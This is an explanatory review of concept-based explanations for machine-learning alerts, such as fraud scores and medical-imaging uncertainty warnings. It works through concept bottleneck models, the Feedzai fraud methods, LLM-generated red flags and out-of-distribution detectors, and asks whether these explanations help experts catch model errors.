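# Concept-based explanations of model alerts and whether they help experts check them

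## What checking an alert involves and what a concept explanation adds

Many organisations use machine-learning models to sort through more cases than their staff could read, such as card payments, chest scans and photographs of skin lesions. Some of the model's outputs, called alerts, go to a person who confirms or rejects them. A concept-based explanation gives reasons for an alert in terms that person already uses at work, such as "suspicious delivery address" for a fraud analyst or "bone spur" for a radiologist. Older kinds of explanation mostly describe the model's inputs, such as pixels or database columns, which often mean little to the person checking the alert. Named reasons are meant to help people confirm the right alerts and reject the wrong ones, but reasons of any kind may make people agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong.

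### How an alert reaches a person

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes in a description of a case and outputs a score, where a higher number means, say, a greater risk of fraud. Somebody then has to turn scores into actions, and banks rarely do it with a single cut-off. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the rule with two thresholds, a low one L and a high one H. For a payment with score S:

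- approve if S ≤ L
- send to an analyst if L < S < H
- block if S ≥ H

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from one large online retailer. The retailer's model scored payments from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved everything under 500 (82.1% of payments) and rejected everything from 617 up (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flagged. They saw each payment's billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card. They could approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. Only 15% of the payments they reviewed were fraudulent.

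### Why most alerts can be false

That 15% is high compared with the fraud rate before any filtering. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number in every half-year from 2022 to 2024.

At a fraud rate of 0.015%, 150 out of a million payments are fraudulent. A model might flag 90% of these frauds and wrongly flag 1% of the honest payments.

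| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,851 | 999,850 |
| Total | 10,134 | 989,866 | 1,000,000 |

The model is right about 99% of the payments, but only one alert in 75 is a real fraud. In general, if p is the fraud rate, s the share of frauds the model flags and q the share of honest payments it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)q). When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on q. Cutting q to 0.1% raises it to about 12%. For half of the alerts to be real, the model could flag no more than about one honest payment in 7,400.

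Accuracy is a poor measure here. A program that approved every payment would be more accurate than the model in the table, at 99.985%. Similarly, an analyst who approved everything in the retailer's review queue would be right 85% of the time but stop no fraud. A better measure of a reviewer's performance is error catching, the share of wrong model outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects.

### Alerts about a case and warnings about the model

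Unlike a fraud alert, which is about a payment, a model warning means that the model's own prediction may be wrong, for example because its confidence is low or the input is unusual. A skin-lesion classifier might label a photograph "benign" but also issue a warning, so the photograph goes to a dermatologist. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes two common ways to produce such warnings. One runs the same image through the network many times, with different parts of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. The other compares the answers of several separately trained models.

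Checking a fraud alert differs from checking a model warning, because a fraud alert is false when the payment was honest and a model warning is false when the prediction was right. In practice, the two tasks overlap. The retailer's analysts saw payments in the middle band because their scores didn't show clearly whether they were fraudulent, so each of those alerts was partly a warning about the model.

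### Confidence scores and calibration

A model's confidence score is its estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of the predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.9 should be correct (*h-calibration*, 2025).

Ordinary training does not guarantee this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in newer networks even as their accuracy improved, and that a very simple fix, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which can make the scores less extreme without changing which answer scores highest. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on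 familiar data and became more overconfident as the data grew less like their training data. Calibration error also rose as the data became less familiar, even after temperature scaling. A warning that depends on low confidence may therefore never fire on a strange input, where it would be most useful.

Because fraud is rare, developers often rebalance the training data by discarding common cases or adding extra rare ones, so that the model has enough fraud to learn from. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating synthetic rare cases, explains that this makes fraud more common in the training data than in reality, so the model's fraud probabilities come out too high. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's corpus reported a calibration measure.

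The distortion can be very large. Suppose a model is trained on an equal mix of fraudulent and honest payments and is perfectly calibrated for that mix. Multiplying the odds from its score by the real odds of fraud, about 0.00015, gives the real-world odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and 99 × 0.00015 is about 0.015, so an alert with a 99% fraud score has roughly a 1.5% chance of being fraud. This correction works when developers have discarded common cases. It fails for SMOTE, according to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), because synthetic cases also change what the rare class looks like.

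People need more than a score to judge a single case, even when the score is well calibrated. If a model gave a score of 0.15 to every payment in the retailer's review queue, it would be calibrated there, but the analysts couldn't use the scores to decide which payments to stop. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) makes the related argument that even calibrated scores can mislead people who process fraud alerts.

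### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input feature or image region by its contribution to the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. SHAP, a widely used method, uses game theory to calculate each feature's "fair share" of the prediction across different combinations of features.

Example-based explanations show reference cases that resemble the new one. Written rationales are a few sentences long and are now usually generated by a language model. They read well, but according to the medical imaging review, they may be after-the-fact stories that do not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

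The different kinds of evidence about an alert can conflict. In one case from *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a classifier gave a fraud probability of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP scores both pointed towards fraud. But the nearest legitimate reference case was closer than the nearest fraudulent one (distances of 0.014 and 0.072), and a software agent wrote a rationale concluding that the case was not fraud. A fixed rule sent the case to a human because of the conflict.

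Concept-based explanations list the concepts a model detected and describe how they bear on its output. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), describes four things that researchers call concepts: attributes that humans define, such as the shape of a beak; clusters of similar samples that a network forms by itself; representative training samples or parts of them; and phrases from a written description of a class. For checking alerts, a concept has to be a property that a person in the field can name and recognise. Human-defined attributes fit that best, since a cluster might correspond to "green birds" or to something nobody has a word for.

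### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct way to get concepts into an explanation is to build the model around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a neural network into two parts:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The encoder g turns it into a list of concept values, and the predictor f computes the answer y from that list alone. Training needs examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. For one task, Koh and colleagues used bird photographs labeled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and the answer was one of 200 species. For another, they used knee x-rays labeled with ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was a grade of arthritis severity.

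The design is meant to let a person edit the list in the middle. For example, a model might choose between two American cuckoos using two concepts, "yellow bill" and "red eye-ring". With made-up weights, the score for the yellow-billed cuckoo is 3 × yellow bill, and the score for the black-billed cuckoo is 2 × red eye-ring. Because of glare in the photo, the encoder outputs 0.9 for yellow bill and 0.8 for red eye-ring. The scores are 2.7 and 1.6, so the model answers "yellow-billed cuckoo". Without needing to know the species, a birder can see in the photo that the bill is black and set that value to 0. The predictor then recalculates the scores as 0 and 1.6 and changes the answer to "black-billed cuckoo".

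On the knee x-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3. The researchers simulated these corrections by filling in the true labels rather than having radiologists make them, and they call their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes experts never misidentify a concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with expert ones on a benchmark of synthetic robots. A concept bottleneck model was right 83.9% of the time without help, 97.3% with perfect corrections to all the concepts, and 90.6% with expert corrections.

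### Concept activation vectors

Many models have no bottleneck, and retraining them is expensive. For these models, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a network's internal activations. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers (the activations), which you can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find the vector for "striped", you collect photos of striped things and some random photos, record the activations of both sets at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

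The next step is to ask whether the direction matters for the answer. Write a(x) for the activations of image x, and h for the network's "zebra" score as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the slope of h in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Kim and colleagues then report the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. That share describes the whole class, so it cannot explain a single alert, although S(x) is specific to one image. Any random set of photos will also produce some vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and drop any concept whose results are not consistent.

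Concepts are harder to read accurately and to correct when they are found after training. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read bird attributes out of a standard network, the error rate was about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. It is also unclear how to edit one concept inside a standard network without disturbing others, so the birder could not easily make the same correction there.

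### The case for concepts and what it depends on

The best argument for expecting a named finding to help more than a heatmap comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). The paper argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If a model draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check the answer by tracing the path. A list of influential features usually offers nothing comparable to check. A concept such as "yellow bill" is a claim about the photo that the birder can check by looking. A heatmap over the bill shows where the important pixels are but not what the model found there.

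For this to work, the person must be able to check the concept against the case, which is sometimes easy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows a picture that the model wrongly labelled "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active. The picture had no such sign, and setting the concept to zero corrected the label. "Suspicious delivery address" is much harder to check, because the analyst needs the customer's history and two competent analysts might disagree.

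The concept must also drive the output. If a network predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the same input, editing a concept does not change the answer, however sensible the concept looks. A bottleneck architecture is supposed to prevent this, but it is not enough on its own. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. In *Measuring What Matters*, one bottleneck variant barely changed its predictions when concepts were corrected, and another got worse, falling from 86.9% to 83.4% after perfect corrections of up to one concept per robot.

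Even when a concept passes both tests, the expert has verified only the finding. How much this helps verify the answer depends on the field. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from roughly the same concepts that the bottleneck model used, so checking the concepts is most of the grading. Fraud is different because a payment can be legitimate even when the delivery address is new and odd.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Persuasiveness is how much an explanation increases people's agreement with the model, whether the model is right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

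Fok considers faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an explanation that lets you verify the answer is useful even if the model reached that answer some other way. This seems right for mazes but is less convincing for concepts. Checking a concept usually doesn't verify the answer itself, so the person has to trust that the model used the finding they just confirmed or corrected.

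## How concepts are attached to fraud alerts

Payment records don't come with labelled attributes, as bird photographs can. A retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but usually has no record of which ones an analyst would have called "suspicious delivery". Many fraud models are also built from decision trees, which have no layer where concepts could be added. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud-detection software, published a series of methods to address these problems. The methods are meant for analysts who review flagged payments and know a lot about fraud but little about machine learning.

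### JOEL: one network for fraud and reasons

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network called JOEL that predicts fraud and the reasons for it together. Fraud analysts first helped the researchers write a taxonomy of the patterns that analysts look for. Narrow patterns such as "malformed address" and "malformed name" sit under a broader concept, "suspicious billing shipping". The paper gives results for twelve broad concepts. Nine are reasons for suspicion, and the other three are reasons to let a payment through: "all details match", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history".

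JOEL is essentially a concept bottleneck model for payments, with a concept layer that feeds the fraud prediction. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = L_fraud + L_concepts

The fraud error also adjusts the concept layer, so training pushes each concept value to match its label and to help catch fraud. Balayan and colleagues concede that the network may not use a concept in the sense its name suggests.

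The comparison covered 71 trained versions each of this chained design and a network that predicts fraud and concepts side by side. With the threshold set so that 3% of honest payments are wrongly flagged, the best chained network caught 22.8% of frauds and the best side-by-side network caught 20.0%. However, some of the side-by-side networks predicted the concepts better.

### Labels from old rules, corrections from analysts

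JOEL needs concept labels for millions of payments, far more than analysts could write by hand. The retailer already had hand-written fraud rules and a record of which rules each payment had triggered. The researchers made 300 links between rules and concepts, with domain specialists supervising. For example, the rule "order contains risky product styles" maps to "suspicious items". A rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in the past week maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". A payment that triggers both rules automatically gets all three labels. The researchers used this technique, called distant supervision, to label 9.3 million payments.

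The labels are noisy because a rule only roughly approximates an analyst's judgement. They also cover the concepts unevenly. Few rules correspond to reasons for approving a payment, because the rules are designed to detect fraud. Only five rules, all of which rarely fired, mapped to "suspicious delivery".

To correct the network, three in-house analysts reviewed 1,561 payments and selected the patterns they noticed after reviewing each one. The researchers used 1,000 of these for further training and tuning, which they call human teaching, and kept 561 for testing. They measured concept prediction by AUC, the chance that a random payment with a given concept gets a higher value than a random payment without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

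| Concept | Tested on rule-based labels | Tested on analysts' labels, before teaching | Tested on analysts' labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

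The 0.84 mostly measures how well the network had learned to predict which rules would fire. The network did barely better than guessing when tested against the analysts' own labels. Some of the drop may come from testing on different payments, but the rule-based and analyst labels also disagreed. A follow-up paper, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), found little overlap between the two sets of labels.

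Teaching improved predictions on average but made them worse for four concepts. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some of the concepts differently. After teaching, all three reasons for approving a payment still had an AUC below 0.5. For example, payments that analysts marked as having a good customer history tended to get lower scores for that concept than other payments did. This is a serious weakness for catching errors, because an analyst would most want those concepts when an alert is false.

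Belém and colleagues tried other ways of combining analysts' labels with rule-based ones. Networks trained on only 842 analyst-labelled payments caught at most about 15% of frauds when 5% of honest payments were wrongly flagged. Training on 4.8 million payments with rule-based concept labels raised this above 50% for most networks but made their concept predictions worse. The best compromise was to train on the large set first, then freeze the early layers and adjust the rest using analysts' labels alone. Compared with the networks trained on the small set, this improved fraud detection by 417.8% and concept prediction by 9.26%. Belém and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in fraud detection comes mostly from having millions more payments with reliable fraud labels.

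### ConceptDistil: a second model that imitates the first

Building concepts into the fraud model can make it catch fewer frauds. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) compared three models on a retailer's payments, again with 5% of honest payments wrongly flagged. A self-explaining network like JOEL caught 60.6% of frauds, an ordinary neural network 65.6%, and LightGBM, a popular program that combines many decision trees, 68.3%. If the retailer replaced LightGBM with the self-explaining network, it would miss about 77 more of every thousand frauds.

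ConceptDistil avoids this cost by leaving the fraud model alone and training a separate explainer beside it. One part of the explainer predicts the concepts. Another part gives each concept a weight for the payment at hand and adds up the results to imitate the fraud model's score:

ŝ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K

Here c₁ to c_K are the predicted probabilities of the K concepts. The weights α are positive and sum to 1. The analyst can therefore get two lists: the concepts present in the payment, and how much each contributed to the imitated score. The combined loss is

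L = λ L_imitation + (1 − λ) L_concepts

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A high λ favours matching the fraud model's score, and a low λ favours getting the concepts right. Values near 0.5 gave the best compromises.

Bento and colleagues also replaced the map from rules to concepts with "concept teachers", simpler models that predict each concept. They trained the teachers on 1,934 of the 2,643 payments that analysts had labelled. The teachers could use information that arrives too late for a live fraud model, such as an analyst's eventual decision. The teachers then labelled about 460,000 uncertain payments to train the explainer. They had a mean AUC of 0.76 on held-out analyst labels, and a concept model trained on their output reached 0.78. That is well above JOEL's 0.61, although the test payments and the list of concepts were different.

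The paper measures imitation by fidelity, which is 1 minus the average gap between the imitated score and the real one.

| Explainer | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.3% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Concepts only | – | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |
| Both, trained together | 91.4% | 0.76 | 97.1% | 0.77 |
| Both, concepts trained first | 88.1% | 0.78 | 94.7% | 0.78 |

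ConceptDistil keeps all of the fraud model's accuracy, and the trade-off occurs in the explainer instead. The explainer also imitates LightGBM, the better fraud model, less easily than it imitates the neural network.

### What good imitation proves

A fidelity of 91.4% means that the imitated score is off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explainer usually comes close to the fraud model's score, and if it didn't, it would be explaining some other score. But high fidelity can be easy to get when scores fall in a narrow range. The retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied had a review band of 0.5 to 0.617 on this scale. Within that band, a program that ignored the payment and always output 0.5585 would have a fidelity of at least 94%. Scores in the ConceptDistil test were probably more spread out, but the paper doesn't include a constant guess among its baselines.

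An explainer can also have high fidelity without being faithful, because it can reach the same score as LightGBM by a different route. LightGBM never computes "suspicious delivery", for example. ConceptDistil has a lot of freedom to match the score because a network computes the weights from the raw payment data, not from the concepts. If the concept probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.85, suitable weights can produce almost any score in between. Shuffling the names of the concepts would not change the fidelity.

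Imitating the fraud model does not show that its alert is right. When the model wrongly flags an honest payment, a perfect imitator produces the same wrong score and gives reasons for it. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents a newer method for training a concept bottleneck to match an existing model, gives the same caveat and warns that plausible concepts can create unwarranted trust.

### One payment from score to check

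Suppose a customer with a four-year-old account orders two pairs of trainers for €310. The fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.56, which puts it in the review band. An explainer built like ConceptDistil, using the six concepts listed in the paper, might produce these numbers (all invented):

| Concept | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious delivery | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.340 |
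| Suspicious device | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 |
| Suspicious items | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Good customer history | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Suspicious email | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Imitated score | | | 0.555 |

The analyst starts with the delivery address and finds that the customer used it two years ago, spelled slightly differently, so the alert's address finding is wrong. The device finding is right, because the customer has never ordered from this phone before, but people do buy new phones. The account also shows four years of undisputed orders, so "good customer history" should have been high. A thief who had taken over the account would also have that history and an unfamiliar phone, so the old delivery address is better evidence that the payment is genuine, and the analyst approves it.

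The analyst used the list to choose what to check and the order history to decide the case. If the analyst set "suspicious delivery" to 0, the explainer's imitation of the fraud score would fall to 0.215, but the fraud model's own score would stay at 0.56, because the explainer doesn't feed into the model. In JOEL, the same correction would change the fraud prediction.

Correcting the customer history from 0.20 to 0.95 would increase the imitated score by 0.075, as if a good record were evidence of fraud. This happens because the formula's weights are never negative, so the presence of a concept can't lower the score.

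### DiConStruct: asking what would have happened

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, also leave the fraud model alone and imitate its score, but they connect the concepts in a causal graph. An arrow from "good customer history" to "suspicious delivery" means that the first affects the second. Weights in this graph can be negative, so a good history can lower the score. In the simpler version of the method, the value of each concept k is

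log-odds(c_k) = b_k + log-odds(u_k) + Σ w_jk × log-odds(c_j)

The sum runs over the concepts with arrows into k, and b_k is a constant. The term u_k is the part of concept k in this payment that the other concepts don't explain. The imitated fraud score has a similar formula, without the u term.

An analyst can use the graph to ask what the score would have been if a concept had been present or absent. The program then keeps the payment's u values, removes all arrows into the chosen concept, sets that concept to a new value and recomputes the score.

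In the trainers example, the analyst could test the effect of a good customer history by raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.8, which multiplies its odds by 16. If the arrow from history to the fraud score has a weight of −0.5, the odds of fraud are divided by 4 (the square root of 16), and the score drops from 0.56 to 0.24. A good history might also make the delivery look less suspicious. If the arrow from history to suspicious delivery has a weight of −0.5 and the arrow from suspicious delivery to fraud has a weight of 0.5, the odds of fraud are also halved, and the score drops further to 0.14.

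Moreira and colleagues call their measure a total effect, which should include the route through delivery and give 0.14. But they describe a calculation that holds the other concepts fixed, which would give 0.24. Both numbers measure an effect on the imitated score, not how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

In the paper's example, "suspicious device" contributed most to the score, and the absence of a good customer history made several suspicious concepts more likely. The credibility of such an explanation depends on whether the arrows in the graph are right. Moreira and colleagues outline a way for experts to draw the graph, but their experiments used three algorithms that infer the arrows from patterns in the data. They also tested a graph with no links between concepts. It imitated the neural network with 96.4% fidelity, compared with 96.6% for the best graph with links. Fidelity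 therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the arrows between concepts are right.

A more flexible version of DiConStruct, whose weights vary from payment to payment, reached about 99% for both the neural network and LightGBM. However, it takes the fraud model's score as an input, so it is partly copying that score.

DiConStruct correctly predicted whether a concept was present about 82.5% of the time, which appears only slightly better than always answering "absent". In the analyst-labelled payments, the six concepts were present only 18.3% of the time on average, so always answering "absent" would be right about 81.7% of the time. AUC is more informative here, and ConceptDistil's AUC of 0.78 on apparently the same data suggests that the concepts are partly predictable.

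Moreira and colleagues also trained a concept bottleneck model to detect fraud directly. It caught 47.5% of frauds, while the neural network caught 63.4%. The gap in the ConceptDistil paper was only five percentage points, so the drop in performance from building concepts into the fraud model seems to depend heavily on how the model is trained.

### What the analysts did

In these studies, analysts helped write the taxonomy and labelled payments. In the JOEL study, the researchers also measured how accurately the three analysts detected fraud, to check that they were good enough to teach the network. Their accuracy was 0.636, 0.612 and 0.597, against a required minimum of 0.5. The researchers measured this before the analysts had seen any explanations, and did not repeat the measurement with explanations on the screen.

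None of the four Feedzai papers measured how analysts make decisions when shown concept explanations, so they provide no evidence on whether these explanations help analysts catch errors or lead them to over-rely. Balayan and colleagues list the effect on users as future work. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran experiments on analysts' decisions, but used feature attributions rather than concept explanations.

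### Language models that write the reasons

Several systems from 2026 attach reasons to financial alerts by using a language model to turn technical output into terms that investigators use, without training a model to predict concepts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. LightGBM scores each customer using 280 features, and SHAP picks out the ten that most affected the score. A language model then writes a short list of "red flags", each of which must name the features it is based on. For instance, it translates txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level.

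These red flags resemble concepts but, unlike JOEL's, they are not separate predictions that can be tested against analysts' labels. Zhang and colleagues instead had evaluators rate the text without knowing which language model had written it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model the bank chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, 3.50 for matching recognised mule behaviour and 2.90 for completeness. A common error across the three language models tested was exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

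All 20 alerts in this test were confirmed mule cases, so the ratings don't cover what the language model writes about innocent customers, for whom a convincing red flag would do the most harm.

The bank's three analysts said the text took less effort than SHAP charts and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, up from 61% under the old rules, but this comparison is between two detection systems and doesn't measure the effect of the explanations. The analysts had also read the red flags, so the 89% would include any alerts they confirmed because the red flags persuaded them.

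*ChequeMark* (2026) uses a similar translation step for cheque fraud. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) adds stricter checks for money-laundering alerts. Its language model must cite a record for each major claim and list evidence that contradicts its recommendation. The system then changes a key fact, for example by removing a link to a high-risk account, and tests whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly. On synthetic data, 98% of citations were valid, but the system scored only 0.76 for responding coherently to changed facts. An analyst who looked up a citation would usually find a real record, but could not assume that the recommendation depended on it.

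## How concepts explain a warning that the model may be wrong

A warning that a model may be wrong needs different reasons from a fraud alert, because the person has to find out why the prediction might be wrong. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a white wolf that a classifier labelled "Samoyed", a breed of fluffy white dog. The label was based on concepts for a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the classifier's uncertainty came from concepts for a wolf's head, fur and legs. Someone who saw only the reasons for the label might well accept it, but the reasons for the uncertainty point to a wolf.

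Some methods use concepts to explain another program's warning, and others use them to decide when to issue one. Researchers have tested both almost entirely on benchmark data, without the people who would receive the warnings.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

A classifier trained on 50 kinds of animal will label any photo as one of the 50, even a photo of a kitchen. Developers therefore often add a detector that scores each input and issues a warning if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score. The warning only marks the input as unusual, without explaining why.

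In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) look for the reasons for a warning in one of the classifier's inner layers. Each concept is a direction in the layer's activations, like a concept activation vector, but nobody has to supply example photos of it. Training finds the directions, and people name them afterwards by looking at images. The program scores each patch of a photo for each concept by measuring how far the patch's activations point in that direction.

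To test whether the concepts account for the detector's behaviour, the researchers discard everything in the layer except the concept scores. A small network tries to rebuild the activations from those scores, and the rest of the classifier and the detector run on the rebuilt version. Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's ability survives:

completeness = (AUC_concepts − 0.5) / (AUC_original − 0.5)

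AUC here measures how well the scores separate ordinary images from unusual ones, and guessing would again give 0.5. If the original detector had an AUC of 0.90 and the rebuilt one 0.82, completeness would be (0.82 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.8.

A complete set of concepts could still be impossible to read, if flagged and accepted images had similar-looking scores. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure concept separability:

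separability = (μ_flagged − μ_accepted)ᵀ S_w⁻¹ (μ_flagged − μ_accepted)

An image's score for each concept is the highest score across its patches. The two μ's are the average scores of flagged and accepted images, and the matrix S_w measures how much the scores vary within the two groups. (The paper writes the same quantity as tr[S_w⁻¹S_b], where S_b is the gap between the averages multiplied by its own transpose.) With a single concept, separability is the squared gap between the averages divided by the spread within the groups. The groups depend on the detector's decisions, so even a bad detector can have highly separable concepts.

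Training rewards completeness and separability as well as accurate classification. It also requires unusual images, which may be hard to get in some fields.

The researchers tried this on a classifier for 50 animals with five detectors. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier's labels kept nearly all of its accuracy, but their detection completeness was 0.774 for the simplest detector and 0.671 for another, called Energy. So concepts that explain a label well can leave out much of what triggers a warning, as with the wolf. The new method raised completeness to 0.960 for the simplest detector and 0.943 for Energy. Without the reward for separability, Energy would have reached 0.965, but the reward slightly raised completeness for the other four detectors.

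The explanation is a bar chart that compares the photo's concept scores with the average for ordinary photos of the predicted class. For "collie", the most important concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". In one example, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector flagged the photo, whose scores were far from the usual collie pattern. Choi and colleagues count this as a detector error because horses were in the training data, but for a person deciding whether to trust the label, the warning was correct. They found that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of such detector errors.

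In another example, the detector failed to flag a photo from outside the animal dataset because the photo scored as high on "furry dog skin" as a normal collie. The researchers call this an understandable mistake because the photo did show furry dog skin.

Choi and colleagues call a user study "the ultimate way" to evaluate explanations, but they did not test theirs with people. They expect such a study to be especially hard to run for detectors, because participants would need a sense of the whole range of ordinary inputs, which a few examples can't give. An experienced radiologist may have that sense for scans in general, but probably not for the scans in a particular model's training data.

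### Concepts behind uncertainty

A familiar kind of input can also leave a classifier unsure. Roberts and colleagues explain this uncertainty in four steps:

1. **Split the inputs.** The program classifies each image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averages the class probabilities p. It then computes their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Two classes at 50% each give an entropy of 1, while 98% and 2% give 0.14. The program fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the images, and the curve with the higher average defines the uncertain group.
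2. **Factorise the activations.** A pretrained network turns patches of the images into activations, none of them negative. For each group, the program arranges these in a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices with A ≈ WVᵀ, also without negative numbers. V holds the concepts, and W records how much of each concept every patch contains. The certain and uncertain groups each get their own concept bank.
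3. **Score the concepts.** The program varies the amounts in W and measures how much of the resulting variation in uncertainty comes from each concept, alone or in combination with others. This measure is the total Sobol index.
4. **Show where they appear.** A map marks the parts of the image where the important concepts occur. Averaging the scores over a whole group also shows which concepts matter most for uncertain images in general.

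Knowing why a model is uncertain could be useful because different causes call for different actions. A blurred photo needs retaking, while a clear photo of an unfamiliar animal may be worth adding to the training data. Roberts and colleagues tested this with a classifier for ten dog breeds. They took 1,000 dog photos, damaged 10% of them with blur or other noise, and added 150 photos of other things. The goal was to pick out uncertain photos worth retraining on and leave the damaged ones until last. Ranking by concepts averaged 88.4 across six kinds of damage, compared with 79.9 for ranking by uncertainty alone (higher is better).

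The method assumes a person looks through the uncertain group's concepts and picks the ones that show noise. In the experiment, a small classifier trained to recognise noise did this instead, so the result doesn't show whether people can do it. The comparison also favours concepts, because the ranking by uncertainty used no information about what noise looks like.

The importance scores from step 3 did worse than measuring how much of each noise concept was present (86.1 against 88.4). Roberts and colleagues suspect that when an image is already very uncertain, changing one concept barely changes the uncertainty. If so, the scores are least reliable for the most uncertain images, which most need explaining.

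They also tested whether concepts help decide which predictions to reject. On 1,000 images, 40% of them from unfamiliar classes, combining concepts with uncertainty gave better accuracy on the remaining images than uncertainty alone. Concepts alone helped at medium rejection rates but hurt at high ones.

Concepts that a program finds by itself can be hard to name. When the researchers applied the method to a language model that predicts people's jobs from their biographies, the most important concept behind uncertain "physician" predictions responded to female pronouns, but also to "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". Its correlation with gender was only 0.3. Removing it reduced a measure of gender bias by 0.0027, out of a possible 0.0069. The concept is useful to a developer looking for bias, but someone checking one biography would struggle to name it.

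### Replacing the confidence score

A program can also use concepts to decide when to warn. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) replace the usual confidence score (the probability of the top class) with ORCA. This method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Each class has K short descriptions, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. For the datasets with few classes, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate candidate descriptions and chose ten per class by hand.

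ORCA ranks the descriptions of all the classes by how well they match the picture and keeps the top K. If the picture clearly shows a camel, camel descriptions should fill most of these places. The basic version predicts the class with the most places, and its confidence is that class's share of them:

confidence = n / K

A rank-aware version gives higher places more weight. The weight of place i is log(K + 2 − i) divided by the sum of these logarithms over all K places. In both versions, ORCA warns if the confidence is below a threshold.

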